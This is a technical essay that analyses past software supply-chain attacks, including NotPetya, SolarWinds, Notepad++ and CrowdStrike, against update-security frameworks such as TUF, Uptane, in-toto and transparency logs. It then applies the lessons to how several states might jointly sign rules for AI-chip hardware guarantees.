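If the attackers controlled only the server, TUF would very probably have stopped the attack in April had M.E.Doc been using it. This assumes that every client had a genuine root file, and that staff kept the targets keys offline and signed only modules they had built themselves. The altered module's hash wouldn't have matched the one in targets.json, and if the attackers had rewritten targets.json, clients would have rejected its signatures. Without the backdoor, the attackers couldn't have used the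 redirected traffic of 27 June to deliver commands.

The attackers could still have withheld genuine updates. If the timestamp key was on the server, they could have done so until the snapshot file expired. An ordinary signature made with an offline key would also have kept the backdoor out, but TUF would have limited how long they could withhold updates and provided a way to replace keys afterwards. Uptane's second repository would have added little, since M.E.Doc didn't choose software separately for each customer.

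This conclusion depends heavily on the keys being offline. The attackers had access to much of the network and might well have reached a signing key on any connected machine.

If the attackers had also been able to get the backdoor signed, they could have used the server's online keys to produce a complete set of valid metadata, and TUF would have accepted the backdoor. They could have gotten it signed by stealing enough targets keys to meet the threshold, or by inserting it into the source code before the company signed it, as the SolarWinds attackers later did. A higher threshold would have helped against the theft of one or two keys, but not against a backdoor in the source code, because honest signers who didn't inspect the code would still have approved the build.

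TUF's recovery provisions would have come too late in this second case. The company could have replaced its keys and published a clean module, but the destructive phase lasted less than three and a half hours, which is shorter than the lifetime of even a timestamp that expires daily.

### The redirected Notepad++ updates

Notepad++ is a free text editor for Windows, popular with programmers. In 2025, attackers used its updater to break into a small number of chosen computers. The developer confirmed the hijacking on 2 February 2026 in a statement reproduced in CERT-Renater's *Notepad++ Hijacked by State-Sponsored Hackers* (2026).

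The updater, called WinGUp, requested the location of the latest version from the Notepad++ website. The site returned a short XML file containing the installer's address, normally on the code-hosting service GitHub. WinGUp downloaded whatever was at that address and ran it.

From June 2025, attackers had access to the server that hosted the Notepad++ website. Hostinger, the company that ran the server, said they searched specifically for the Notepad++ domain and did not target other customers on the server. When certain users requested an update, the attackers sent them the address of a malicious installer. Everyone else still got the real one, which made the attack hard to notice. HTTPS did not prevent the attack because the attackers were interfering at the hosting company, where the encrypted connection ended.

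Kaspersky's *The Notepad++ supply chain attack* (2026) traced malicious updates from late July to October. It found about a dozen targeted machines, belonging to a government organisation in the Philippines, a financial organisation in El Salvador, an IT provider in Vietnam and individuals in three countries. Kaspersky could see only what its own products had recorded, so there were probably more. Help Net Security's *Notepad++ secures update channel in wake of supply chain compromise* reports that Palo Alto Networks researchers later found victims in the United States and Europe, and that the security company Rapid7 attributed the campaign to Lotus Blossom, a Chinese state-sponsored group.

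The attackers lost access to the server on 2 September, when routine maintenance updated its system software. But they still had credentials for one of Hostinger's internal services, which Hostinger says could have let them keep redirecting traffic until 2 December. Kaspersky saw malicious updates resume in mid-September, so the attackers probably did use these credentials. A large part of the campaign took place after they had lost the server. A copied key also still works after an intruder loses access, so under TUF an operator who discovers a break-in has to replace every online key the intruder could have copied.

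WinGUp accepted an unsigned XML file, so it could not detect a changed download address, and it ran the installer without checking its signature. Notepad++ (2025) announced the first fix on 9 December. From version 8.8.9, the updater verifies the installer's certificate and signature and stops if either is wrong. The project also began signing the XML file, and version 8.9.2, released in February 2026, made the updater check that signature too. The developer advised existing users to download a new version manually because the updater they already had was vulnerable.

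Assuming that the targets keys were not on Hostinger's server, TUF would almost certainly have blocked the malicious installers, because their hashes would not have matched the one in targets.json, however carefully the attackers picked their victims. Under the same assumption, Uptane's full verification would also have blocked them.

The much simpler check in version 8.8.9 would also have stopped these installers. The developer now calls the update process "effectively unexploitable", which seems fair for forged installers. But no expiry date for the XML file appears in published descriptions of the repairs. If the file has none, an intruder on the web server could keep returning an old copy with a valid signature, and users would not learn of the next security fix. TUF's timestamp role is designed to prevent this, but how much it would have limited such an attack depends on whether the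 intruder also had the timestamp key.

### Nvidia's stolen certificates

In early 2022, the extortion group Lapsus$ stole a large amount of data from the chip maker Nvidia. It threatened to publish the data unless Nvidia removed the limits on cryptocurrency mining from its RTX 30 graphics cards, according to Windows Central's *Leaked NVIDIA data is being used to bypass Windows security*. The demand applied to cards Nvidia had already sold.

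Lapsus$ claimed to have a terabyte of Nvidia's data and published about 20 gigabytes. The published files included two of the certificates Nvidia used to sign Windows drivers and programs, along with their signing keys. One certificate had been valid from 2011 to 2014 and the other from 2015 to 2018, according to HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware*. Within days, other people were using the keys to sign malware, including backdoors and a password-stealing tool. The reports don't suggest that these keys could authorise firmware for the graphics cards.

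Both certificates had expired years earlier, but Windows makes exceptions so that old hardware keeps working. It accepts a driver signed with an expired certificate if a recognised authority issued that certificate before 29 July 2015, as Vumetric's *Leaked stolen Nvidia key can sign Windows malware* (2022) explains. The older Nvidia certificate qualified. For certificates issued later, Windows requires a trusted timestamp, according to ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection*. (This is a mark on the signed file and has nothing to do with TUF's timestamp role.)

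Newer computers were safer from the leaked Nvidia certificates. *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse* notes that Windows 10 from build 1607 on, with Secure Boot switched on, requires a stricter type of driver certificate than either of these. It also says that the Windows driver check doesn't enforce revocation, the cancellation of a certificate. Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* says that Windows does reject drivers signed with revoked certificates, but that revocation happens only after someone has noticed the malware and told Microsoft. One of the Nvidia certificates had already been used to sign a malicious driver before it was revoked.

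Adding TUF to Nvidia's updater would probably not have helped. In the reported cases, attackers used the certificates to make malware look genuine and had their own ways of getting it onto a computer. The updater checks only the files it downloads. A chip that checked its updates but not the firmware it started would have the same gap.

TUF could have helped if Windows had checked each driver against a current TUF list every time it loaded one. Nvidia could then have dropped its retired keys without disabling its old drivers, as long as it kept those drivers' hashes on a list signed with its current keys. A new file signed with the 2011 key would not have been on that list, so Windows would have refused to load it.

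This verdict rests on three assumptions. Somebody would have to keep approving old drivers, and Sophos counts millions of expired ones. Computers would need fresh metadata even when offline for long periods. The attacker would also have to be unable to replace the computer's root file, which is doubtful if he already has enough control to install a driver.

### Flame's forged certificate

The makers of Flame, espionage malware discovered in 2012, obtained a Microsoft signature without stealing a key. Microsoft issued certificates to companies that ran its Terminal Server product so that they could manage their user licences. These certificates traced back to an authority that Windows trusted for Microsoft's own software, and Microsoft had not properly restricted what they could sign. Flame's makers also exploited a known weakness in MD5, an old hash function, to forge a certificate that newer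 versions of Windows would accept. An infected computer could then pose as the Windows Update server to others on its local network and give them Flame as a genuine Microsoft update. The Update Framework specifies that clients should trust a party only for the files that the root role assigns to it. A TUF client would probably have rejected Flame, provided that Microsoft had kept licensing keys out of root.json's list of keys for approving updates and hadn't used MD5 in the update metadata.

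### The cases side by side

The judgments in this table assume that every client started with a genuine root file and, except in the second row, that the attackers couldn't sign for the targets role.

| Attack | Point of entry | Check that would probably have helped | Damage remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, if the attackers held only the server | Stolen administrator credentials | Targets signatures and file hash | Withheld updates |
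| NotPetya, if they could also get code signed | The signing keys, or the source code before signing | None for poisoned code; a threshold if they had stolen too few keys | Nearly all of it, since the destruction took only hours |
| Notepad++ | Web host, then retained credentials | Targets signatures and file hash, or a plain check of the installer's signature | Withheld updates |
| Nvidia certificates | Leaked signing keys | A current list of approved drivers, checked whenever Windows loads one | Malware on computers without fresh metadata or with an altered root file |
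| Flame | Licensing certificates that Windows also trusted for software | A root file naming the only keys allowed to approve updates | The first infected computer on each network |

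## When the rightful signer signs a bad update

TUF and Uptane verify that the right parties approved a file and, within the limits of its expiry date, that they haven't since replaced it. Neither checks whether the file is harmless, so both would have accepted the NotPetya backdoor if M.E.Doc's own staff had signed it. Rightful signers may approve a harmful file because an intruder changed it before it reached them, someone bribed or coerced them, or they made a mistake.

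### How SolarWinds came to sign a backdoor

SolarWinds, a company in Texas, sells Orion, a program for monitoring large computer networks. According to GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit office, intruders were in the company's network as early as January 2019. The US government later identified them as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. They reached Orion's customers in the following steps:

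1. They spent at least nine months studying the company's systems, and SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* says they probably copied source code.
2. In October 2019 they tested whether they could add code to a release of Orion.
3. In February 2020 they began inserting a backdoor, now known as SUNBURST. They did this on a build server, a machine that compiles source code into the program customers run.
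4. SolarWinds signed the compiled files as usual. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), which first described the attack, found a backdoored file that SolarWinds had signed on 24 March.
5. SolarWinds posted the updates on its website, where customers could download them from late March to early June.
6. On a customer's server, the backdoor waited 12 to 14 days. It then looked up an internet address that contained the name of the customer's network in coded form. The reply either shut the backdoor down for good or sent it to another server for commands.
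7. In June the intruders removed their code from the company's build systems. SolarWinds learned of the attack on 12 December.

CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* explains the third step. SUNSPOT was a program the intruders installed on the build server. Once a second, it looked for a running copy of Microsoft's build tool. If the tool was compiling Orion, SUNSPOT checked that the source file InventoryManager.cs was the expected version, saved a copy, and substituted a version containing the backdoor. It restored the original when the build finished. If the check failed, SUNSPOT left the file alone, probably because a broken build would have made the developers investigate. The added code also switched off compiler warnings about itself, which might otherwise have appeared in the build log.

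The company's source code repository never changed, so a developer could have reviewed every line in it and found nothing wrong.

Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version. SolarWinds complains that news reports mistook this for the number of customers hacked. Some never installed the update, and others installed it on servers with no internet access, where the backdoor couldn't receive commands. The company estimates from a sample of address lookups that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 customers. SecurityWeek reports a US government count of roughly 100 companies and nine federal agencies. On either figure, the attackers hacked less than 1 percent of the customers who had downloaded the backdoor.

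### Would several signers have noticed?

If SolarWinds had used TUF, with five people in different countries holding offline targets keys and a threshold of three signatures, the build server would still have produced the backdoored update. Three keyholders would have signed its hash, and the snapshot and timestamp roles would have listed it as current. Every check on the customer's machine would have passed. Uptane's second repository wouldn't have helped, because both repositories would have listed a file from the same build. The freshness checks would only have moved customers to the backdoored version sooner, so an Orion server that a freeze attack had kept on its January version would have been safer.

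Whether five people would have been more likely than one to notice the backdoor depends on what they examined. The source code and the build log looked normal. A week-long trial would have ended before the backdoor became active. FireEye also found that the backdoor stayed inactive on computers that weren't part of an organisation's network and while certain security tools were running.

Customers had far longer to notice the backdoor than any signer would have had. SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* describes two customer reports that, in hindsight, may have been related to the attack. The company investigated one of them with the customer and two outside security firms, and nobody found the backdoor. To catch it before release, signers would probably have had to compile the source code themselves, on machines the intruders hadn't reached, and compare the result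 with the build they were asked to sign.

A signature threshold counts only approvals. Under a 3-of-5 rule, clients would accept an update signed by three signers even if the other two had found a backdoor and refused to sign. The signers therefore need a separate agreement that one objection halts a release until they have resolved it.

### ShadowHammer

ASUS computers come with a program called Live Update, which installs new drivers and firmware. In the ShadowHammer attack, made public in 2019, ASUS's own servers distributed a backdoored version of this program that carried a genuine ASUS signature. The backdoor compared the computer's MAC address, a number that identifies its network adapter, with a built-in list of targets. Kaspersky researchers extracted more than 600 target addresses from over 200 samples.

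Estimates of how many computers received the backdoor vary widely. CNCF's *ShadowHammer* cites over 57,000 among Kaspersky's users alone and a possible total of more than a million, while CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2019-007* (2019) gives roughly 500,000.

The ASUS attack is less clearly a case of the rightful signer being deceived than SolarWinds is. Kaspersky's *Operation ShadowHammer* (2019) says the attackers altered older versions of ASUS software and signed them with stolen certificates. If they copied the signing keys, a threshold of offline keys might have stopped them. If they instead got ASUS's own systems to sign the files, a threshold would have helped only if the signers could recognise a file that ASUS hadn't built.

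### CrowdStrike's faulty update

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike caused a worldwide computer outage with a faulty update. No attacker was involved. CrowdStrike's Falcon program runs deep inside Windows and looks for signs of an attack. The company regularly sends it small data files describing new kinds of suspicious behaviour. One of that day's new rules examined a 21st input value, but Falcon supplied only 20. Falcon tried to read the missing value from memory past the end of the input list, and Windows crashed.

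Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the computers crashed each time they restarted, so they couldn't download the correction and staff had to repair them by hand.

The file was authentic and current, so TUF would have delivered it. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had also approved it because of a bug. The company already let customers delay new versions of the Falcon program, but it sent these data files to everyone at once. Afterwards it made Falcon check the number of values before reading them, tested the files more thoroughly, and began releasing them in stages to larger and larger groups of computers. It also gave customers more control over when they received the files.

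A rule update for an AI chip could fail in the same way. The new rule might be only a number or a table, but the guarantee processor's trusted code would have to read it. If that code mishandled the rule, the chip might stop and be unable to fetch a replacement. Rule changes therefore need the same testing as firmware changes.

### Signed records of each build step

A signature on a finished program says nothing about how someone made it. in-toto, which McCann (2026), in *Cryptographic Registry Provenance*, describes as an extension of TUF, adds this information. The project's owner signs a layout, which lists the steps for making the software and who may carry out each one. Whoever performs a step signs a record of it, including the hashes of the files that went in and came out. A verifier then compares the records with the layout. For Orion, simplified records might have looked like this:

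```
step      signed by         files in                    files out
write     developer         none                        InventoryManager.cs  3a1f...
build     build server      InventoryManager.cs 3a1f... component            e94c...
package   release server    component e94c...           update               70bd...
```

If an intruder replaced the component between the build server and the release server, the hashes in the second and third rows would no longer match. So in-toto would have exposed an attack like the one on M.E.Doc, if the attackers there did swap the file after the company built it.

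in-toto would probably have missed SUNSPOT. Its usual recording tool hashes the input files before it runs a build command and the output files afterwards, but SUNSPOT changed the source file only after the build had started. The build server would have signed a record listing the genuine InventoryManager.cs as an input and the compiled component as an output, with nothing to indicate that the component contained a backdoor. The intruders might also have been able to make the server sign any record they liked.

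Two large repositories, npm (since 2023) and PyPI (since 2024), publish signed statements about how packages were built, according to McCann. These statements identify the build service and the source, but they too depend on the build service being trustworthy.

### Rebuilding from source

A better test for SUNSPOT is to compile the same source code on another machine and compare the two files. This ordinarily produces many false alarms, because build tools often insert the time, a random number or details of the hardware into the program. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who starts with the same source and tools gets the same file, bit for bit.

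Guix achieves this for many packages by running each build in an isolated environment that contains only the listed inputs. Courtès describes two commands for checking the results. One rebuilds a package and reports any difference from the existing copy, and the other compares a user's copy with those on several servers.

If someone had done this with Orion on a clean machine, the hashes would have differed, and SolarWinds could have found the backdoor before releasing it. Since the attack, SolarWinds has been building its software in three separate environments, each with its own login credentials, and comparing the results. An intruder would now have to alter all three builds in the same way. But one company runs all three, and the 2020 intruders had been in its network for about a year before they inserted the backdoor. Independent parties would be harder to compromise together. They would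 need Orion's source code, however, which SolarWinds doesn't publish. (States asked to approve rules for AI chips could demand the source code so that they can do their own builds.)

If independent builders all use the same malicious compiler, they will all get the same malicious program. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described such a compiler decades ago. Inspecting its source code may not help, because people usually compile a new compiler with an older one, which can pass on the malicious code. Guix once depended on about 250 megabytes of prebuilt programs that nobody could realistically inspect. By May 2022, according to Courtès, its developers could build everything from source, starting with a program of a few hundred bytes.

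Rebuilding also can't detect a backdoor that an authorised developer puts in the source code. It wouldn't have prevented the CrowdStrike outage either, because a second build of the faulty file would have been identical to the first.

### Split views

In a split view, a repository shows different clients different files, each correctly signed. Suppose a government orders the PDF reader company to spy on one customer. The company signs two different targets.json files, both numbered version 8, and a matching snapshot and timestamp for each. One targets.json file lists a program with a back door and goes only to that customer, while the other lists the normal program and goes to everyone else. The customer's client finds valid signatures, current dates and version numbers that have never gone down. It can't detect the split because it can compare the files only with its own history.

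*Speranza* (Merrill, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2023) notes that TUF doesn't prevent a rightful signer from signing a bad update. Such an update is even harder to recognise when it comes from Uptane's Director repository, because the Director is supposed to give each car different instructions. The Image repository's list should be the same for every car, so a difference there would be suspicious, but a car can't see what the others receive.

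The SolarWinds and ShadowHammer attacks were less selective at the delivery stage, since they also delivered a backdoor to many thousands of customers who were not targets. In ShadowHammer, the attack on ASUS, customers may have received different versions of the backdoor, because the samples contained different lists of targets.

### Public logs

A transparency log is a public list. Its operator can add entries, but nobody can remove or change one without being noticed. A client refuses any update that isn't in the log. To attack one customer, the company would have to publish the backdoored program's hash in the log, where others could find it.

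Most such logs use a Merkle tree, a structure that summarises a long list in one hash. Let H be a hash function and suppose that the log has four entries, a, b, c and d. Leaving out some technical details, the summary, called the root hash, is

R = H( H(H(a), H(b)), H(H(c), H(d)) )

To show that c is in the list, the log sends the client two hashes, H(d) and H(H(a), H(b)). The client computes H(c), combines it with the other two, and checks that the result is R. Each time the list doubles, the proof grows by one hash, so a list of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash takes 32 bytes. A similar proof shows that a new root hash covers all the old entries in their original order.

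The clients only check that an entry is present. Other programs, called monitors, must read the entries and look for problems. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (Hof and Carle, 2017) describes such a system for Debian's APT. The system records the source code of every package, so a monitor can rebuild the program and compare it with the one users receive. Hof and Carle tested it by replaying more than 3,000 Debian updates from a two-year period, and found many irregularities.

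Hof and Carle also describe an attack that a log alone doesn't prevent. An attacker prepares a malicious version 1.2.1 and a clean version 1.3.0, logs both, and offers 1.2.1 only to the victim. Everyone else gets 1.3.0 immediately afterwards. The log contains the malicious version, but hardly anyone has a reason to look at it, and a dishonest maintainer won't report it. They propose publishing updates only at fixed times, or raising an alarm when two versions appear in quick succession. If the program doesn't match its source code, the archive that built it is at fault. If the source code contains the back door, the log shows which maintainer signed it.

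A log of Orion updates would have recorded the backdoored files like any others. Without the source code, outside monitors could have confirmed only that every customer was offered the same files. Even a monitor that can rebuild a program from its source code may find the problem only after clients have installed it, and NotPetya did most of its damage within hours.

### Witnesses

The log's operator, or a thief who has the log's signing key, can also present a split view by showing the victim a different list from the one everyone else sees. Monitors can compare the root hashes they have received, but this doesn't help a victim whose internet connection the attacker controls. Hof and Carle have the log submit its root hashes to a second log with a different operator, so that an attacker must defeat both logs.

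*Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) proposes a check that the client can make without contacting anyone. Independent witnesses sign each new root hash or update, and the client accepts it only if it carries enough of their signatures. The witnesses can check that the log hasn't removed anything and that each version number has only one program. Unlike approvers, they don't need to judge whether an update is good.

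The number of signatures clients require determines how many dishonest witnesses an attacker needs to get two conflicting lists accepted. Suppose there are 10 witnesses and clients require 7 signatures. Two conflicting lists would need 14 signatures, so at least 4 witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. If clients required only 5, an attacker could get 5 honest witnesses to sign one list and the remaining 5 to sign the other. In general, with n witnesses and w required signatures, at least 2w − n witnesses must sign both lists. Syta and colleagues mention 50 percent as a possible requirement. At that level the attacker could still deceive a client, but honest witnesses would between them have seen both lists and could expose the conflict by publishing what they had signed.

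A large group of witnesses is harder to corrupt than a small one, but a list of 8,000 Ed25519 signatures takes up about half a megabyte. Syta and colleagues combined the signatures into a single signature of roughly 100 bytes. In their tests, 8,000 witnesses could sign a statement in about two seconds.

They argue that witnesses also deter attackers who want to remain hidden, because using a stolen key exposes the result to public scrutiny. This is persuasive for an attack on a single customer, but less so for the SolarWinds attack. Publishing a file helps only if someone can tell what is wrong with it, and the SolarWinds attackers let their backdoor go out to thousands of organisations and went undetected for more than eight months.

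### Releasing an update in stages

In a staged rollout, the operator releases an update to a small group of devices, watches for problems, and then gradually sends it to the rest. If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty file to a random 1 percent of the computers that later crashed, it would have disabled about 85,000 instead of 8.5 million. The crashes were immediate and obvious, so the company could have stopped the rollout there.

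Staging works poorly against a patient attacker. If the update had gone first to 1 percent of Orion's 18,000 customers, that group would have been 180 organisations, and on average no more than one of them would have been among those the attackers went on to hack. The backdoor would also have done nothing for the first 12 days. Waiting a month before the wider release would have outlasted this delay, but more than eight months passed before anyone identified the backdoor.

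Each stage also leaves the remaining devices on the old version for longer, which is dangerous if the update fixes a flaw that attackers are already using. An operator can shorten the stages for urgent fixes, but an attacker who controls the release process can then label a malicious update as urgent.

During a staged rollout, devices legitimately receive different files, which could hide a split view. The operator can reduce this risk by logging the new version before the first stage and choosing the first group by a public random draw. Without the draw, whoever selects the first group could fill it with the intended victims and cancel the rollout before any other device received the update.

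## Who would sign rules for AI chips

AI accelerators already accept signed updates, but only from companies. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* explains that on a device with Secure Boot, a component runs only firmware that its manufacturer has signed. Several manufacturers supply parts for each accelerator, so it can have several signers, each with sole control over its own part. If a guarantee processor enforced rules that several states had agreed on, those states wouldn't want a manufacturer or any one government to be able to change the rules alone.

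### What exists and what is only proposed

Some of the necessary technology is already in use. Nvidia's confidential computing feature lets a chip give signed evidence of the software it is running. In April 2025 the feature was an early release that worked on only one server at a time, and Nvidia didn't claim that it could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. By December 2025 Nvidia had built software that could indicate which country a chip was operating in, and planned to make it optional for customers. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have some form of location verification. These measures provide information about a chip, but they don't let a group of states change what it will do.

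FlexHEGs had reached the early prototype stage by 2025. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) mentions a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf components for less than $5,000 a unit, mostly for the AI processor. It wasn't meant to meet all of the paper's security requirements. Another prototype monitored an accelerator's power use. *Technical Options* suggests a development programme costing $10 million to $100 million. It estimates that deployment could follow in two to four years if the parts fit existing accelerators easily, and would otherwise have to wait for the chip designers.

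The schemes for states to sign rules together are still proposals.

### Counting signatures on a firmware file

*Technical Options* gives short pseudocode for approving updates by k of n parties. The guarantee processor receives the new firmware, a list of signatures with the signers' names, a list of authorised signers with their public keys, and the number k. It hashes the firmware and checks each signature against the hash, skipping any signer who isn't on the authorised list or has already been counted. It accepts the firmware once it has k valid signatures.

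TUF's signature check is much the same, but it counts keys, while the pseudocode counts names. If someone listed the same key under two names, the pseudocode would count its holder as two signers.

The larger differences are in what the signatures cover.

| Question | Pseudocode | Elsewhere in the paper | TUF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this older than what the chip has? | No check | Asks for rollback protection | Version numbers |
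| Is it still current? | No check | Proposes expiring licences that state a minimum version | Expiry dates |
| What kind of update is it? | No check | Suggests different thresholds for different kinds | Separate roles |

By itself, the pseudocode would let a chip holder roll back from a repaired version of the firmware to a flawed one.

The paper suggests requiring a supermajority for changes to the whole system but fewer signatures for changing a number within an agreed range. The pseudocode takes the required number of signatures, k, as given. If the sender could declare the kind of update, an attacker could label new firmware as a small adjustment and get it accepted with fewer signatures. The guarantee processor therefore has to determine the kind of update from the signed contents, as a TUF client does when it reads a file's role.

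The pseudocode also allows an update to replace the list of signers without checking that the new signers can sign. A typing error in the new keys could leave every chip requiring signatures that nobody can make. TUF prevents this by requiring a new root file to be signed by a threshold of the new keys as well as the old ones.

These omissions are reasonable in pseudocode meant only to illustrate the counting step, but an engineer who implemented nothing else would have threshold signatures without most of TUF's other protections.

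### When every approver must sign

The 2024 report proposed that a quorum of parties sign each firmware update. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) starts from a stricter arrangement in which all the approvers must sign. The approvers would be a small group of major states or blocs, whose public keys would go into the guarantee processor when the device was assembled. Smaller states could share one approver's seat. Each update would expire after a set time, perhaps three months, but some of the approvers, such as a majority, could extend it.

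Requiring every approver to agree makes it hard for one group to use the rules for its own political ends. It also means that the chips guard against a risk only if the approver least worried about it consents. Adding approvers strengthens the protection against abuse, but it slows decisions and makes it more likely that one of them will tolerate a given risk.

The main alternative to unanimity is voting. States might have different numbers of votes, and even a large company might negotiate one. Aarne and Petrie warn that the majority could then write a rule that slows down a type of chip used mostly by one state, or threaten such a rule to make a leading AI developer share its technology. If a change needs k of n votes, a state can block it alone only with at least n − k + 1 votes. Aarne and Petrie give n − k, which is one too few, since a state with 3 of 10 votes can't stop a change that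 needs the other 7. Major states would probably demand enough votes for a veto, which would bring back something close to unanimity. However, a state that didn't know whether it would end up in the majority or alone might accept voting without a veto.

The power to extend old rules has its own risks. If one approver's signature were enough, an approver could join the others in signing a stricter rule, then secretly extend the old one for chips in its own data centers. Those chips would have no way to detect the new rule. If extensions needed nearly everyone's signature, a few approvers could threaten to let all the chips lock by refusing to sign.

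Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's key in a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign two conflicting extensions. They leave the details to further research.

### Five approvers and five duties

To see how TUF's roles might fit such an agreement, suppose five approvers, P, Q, R, S and T, each have three offline keys for each offline duty and one online key for timestamps. For an offline duty, a chip counts an approver as having signed only if the approver has signed with two of its three keys for that duty. The thresholds below are a worked example, not a proposal from the flexHEG papers.

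| Duty | TUF role | Approvers who must sign | Refusals that block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing who may sign | Root | 5 of 5 | 1 |
| Changing the rules | Targets | 5 of 5 | 1 |
| Urgent security fixes | A delegated role, for firmware only | 4 of 5 | 2 |
| Keeping the current rules in force | Snapshot, signed monthly | 3 of 5 | 3 |
| Routine timestamps | Timestamp, signed daily | 2 of 5 | 4 |

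Rule changes need all five signatures for the reasons Aarne and Petrie give, so the root file must need all five too. If four were enough, P, Q, R and S could sign a new root file that leaves out T's keys, and then pass any rule they liked.

Urgent fixes need only four signatures, so that one approver can't block the repair of a known flaw. Requiring three would be faster, but firmware controls how a chip reads its rules, so a malicious fix could do as much damage as a malicious rule.

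If the monthly snapshot needs signatures from three approvers, at least three would have to conspire to revive an old rule, and at least three would have to refuse to sign before the chips stopped. TUF's timestamp role usually needs only one key. Here, though, the chip holder may want a freeze, which keeps newer rules from reaching its chips, and an approver may be willing to help, so the timestamp needs signatures from two approvers' servers.

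This arrangement departs from TUF in two ways. TUF counts keys rather than approvers. With fifteen keys and a threshold of ten, P, Q and R could sign with all nine of their keys and would need only one of S's to outvote T. The chip therefore has to first count each approver's keys and then count the approvers.

The other change in this example is that the root file and the rules expire only after the chip's expected life. If they expired every year and needed five signatures to renew, any one approver could shut down every chip by withholding a signature. The monthly snapshot instead limits how long a chip can run without renewed approval. With these late expiry dates, three dishonest approvers could keep chips on old rules indefinitely, whereas in an ordinary TUF repository they could do so only until the targets file expired.

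### One stolen key

If a thief copies one of P's offline keys, he can't sign in P's name, because that takes two keys. P then asks the others to sign a new root file that replaces the stolen key.

A thief with two of P's keys can supply P's signature, but he still needs four more approvers to change a rule, so the keys are of little use to him on their own. They could be much more useful to the other approvers. If Q stole the keys or bought them from the thief, P would lose its veto, because Q, R, S and T could pass a "unanimous" rule that P had never seen.

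P's original keys still work, so P can sign a new root file. But that file needs all five signatures, and the states that benefit from the theft can delay it. An agreement would have to require approvers to sign such replacements promptly, but chips can't enforce this.

A thief needs two timestamp keys to freeze updates, and the freeze lasts only until the snapshot expires, at most a month later.

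### One approver refuses to sign

If T refuses to sign anything, the others can't change the rules or the list of signers. They can still keep the current rules in force, issue timestamps and repair firmware, so the chips continue to work.

If S joins T, repairs stop too. If R also joins, nobody can sign the next snapshot. All five approvers' chips then stop within a month, assuming the guarantee processors block computing when the current snapshot expires.

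Without a way to extend old rules, one approver's refusal to sign an update would have been enough to lock the chips. Aarne and Petrie describe how an approver could exploit this by first finding a way around the controls on its own chips and then refusing to sign any update. Its rivals' chips would lock while its own kept running. With a threshold of three, it would need two other approvers to refuse as well.

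If T permanently refused to sign or lost its keys, the approvers could not issue any new rules without replacing the chips. *Technical Options* cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that older chips stop being useful for frontier AI development between 2.7 and 3.9 years after a new generation launches. New chips could carry a new list of signers, so a deadlock at the frontier might last only a few years, though that is still a long time if the rules have a serious gap.

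### An approver that blocks a repair

A harder case arises if T finds a flaw in the guarantee processor's firmware that lets T ignore the rules. The others learn of the flaw and write a fix, but T refuses to sign it. Aarne and Petrie warn that this could leave one state free of the rules while its rivals remained bound, and that the possibility alone might deter major states from a ruleset-based agreement. Under full unanimity, the others couldn't even lift the rules on their own chips without T's consent.

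In the five-approver example, P, Q, R and S can sign the repair without T. The repair must still reach T's own chips, which T would prefer to leave unrepaired. The repair would also fail if one other approver sided with T, if the flaw were physical and firmware could not fix it, or if T kept the flaw secret.

The power to make repairs also weakens T's veto, because the other four approvers could call a new restriction a security fix. A TUF-style delegation could confine the fix to the firmware folder, but altered firmware might misread the rules file. The approvers could limit the damage by keeping the code that checks signatures separate and requiring all five signatures to replace it. But if the flaw were in that code, T could again block the repair.

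So an approver with a complete veto over rule changes can also block repairs, unless the chip can tell a repair from a disguised rule change. Letting T inspect each fix's source code and rebuild the fix from it would help T expose abuse, but not prevent it. For most firmware flaws, the four-signature rule seems the better compromise, because a state that expects to break the rules has the strongest reason to want a veto over repairs.

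### A Director for chips

States may want different rules for chips that train new AI models and chips that only run finished ones, rather than the single set of rules assumed so far. They may also need to change rules faster than five governments can fetch offline keys. Dalrymple (2025), who developed the original flexHEG concept, suggests in *flexHEG* that new policies might have to reach chips as often as every ten minutes so that governments can respond to an AI emergency.

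Uptane's two repositories offer a way to do this. One, equivalent to Uptane's Image repository, would list every rule that all five approvers had accepted. The other, the Director, would specify which of those rules each chip should use, and could sign its instructions automatically. The guarantee processor would install a rule only if both repositories listed it. In an emergency, the Director could quickly switch chips to a stricter rule that the approvers had signed months earlier.

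An intruder who broke into the Director couldn't invent a rule, but could assign an outdated permissive one or give conflicting rules to chips working on the same training run. As in Uptane, the approvers could number the rules and state which chip types and combinations each one allows. Every chip would have to check these limits.

A Director's legitimate operator could also abuse it. Petrie and colleagues observe that a shared ruleset makes it difficult to target one company or person, because the same rules apply to everyone. A Director removes that protection, since its operator could apply the strictest approved rule to a political opponent's chips and a lenient one to a friend's. If the approved list included an emergency rule that stopped all computing, the operator would have an off-switch for every chip.

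There are legitimate reasons to treat chips individually. Aarne and Petrie discuss a state that claims some of its chips have gone missing, when it may have moved them to a secret data center. Refusing to renew those chips' operating licences would stop them working, if the licensing system is sound, and would reassure other states. To make such powers harder to abuse, Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, so a chip would stop only if all of them refused. But this would also let one friendly state keep smuggled chips running.

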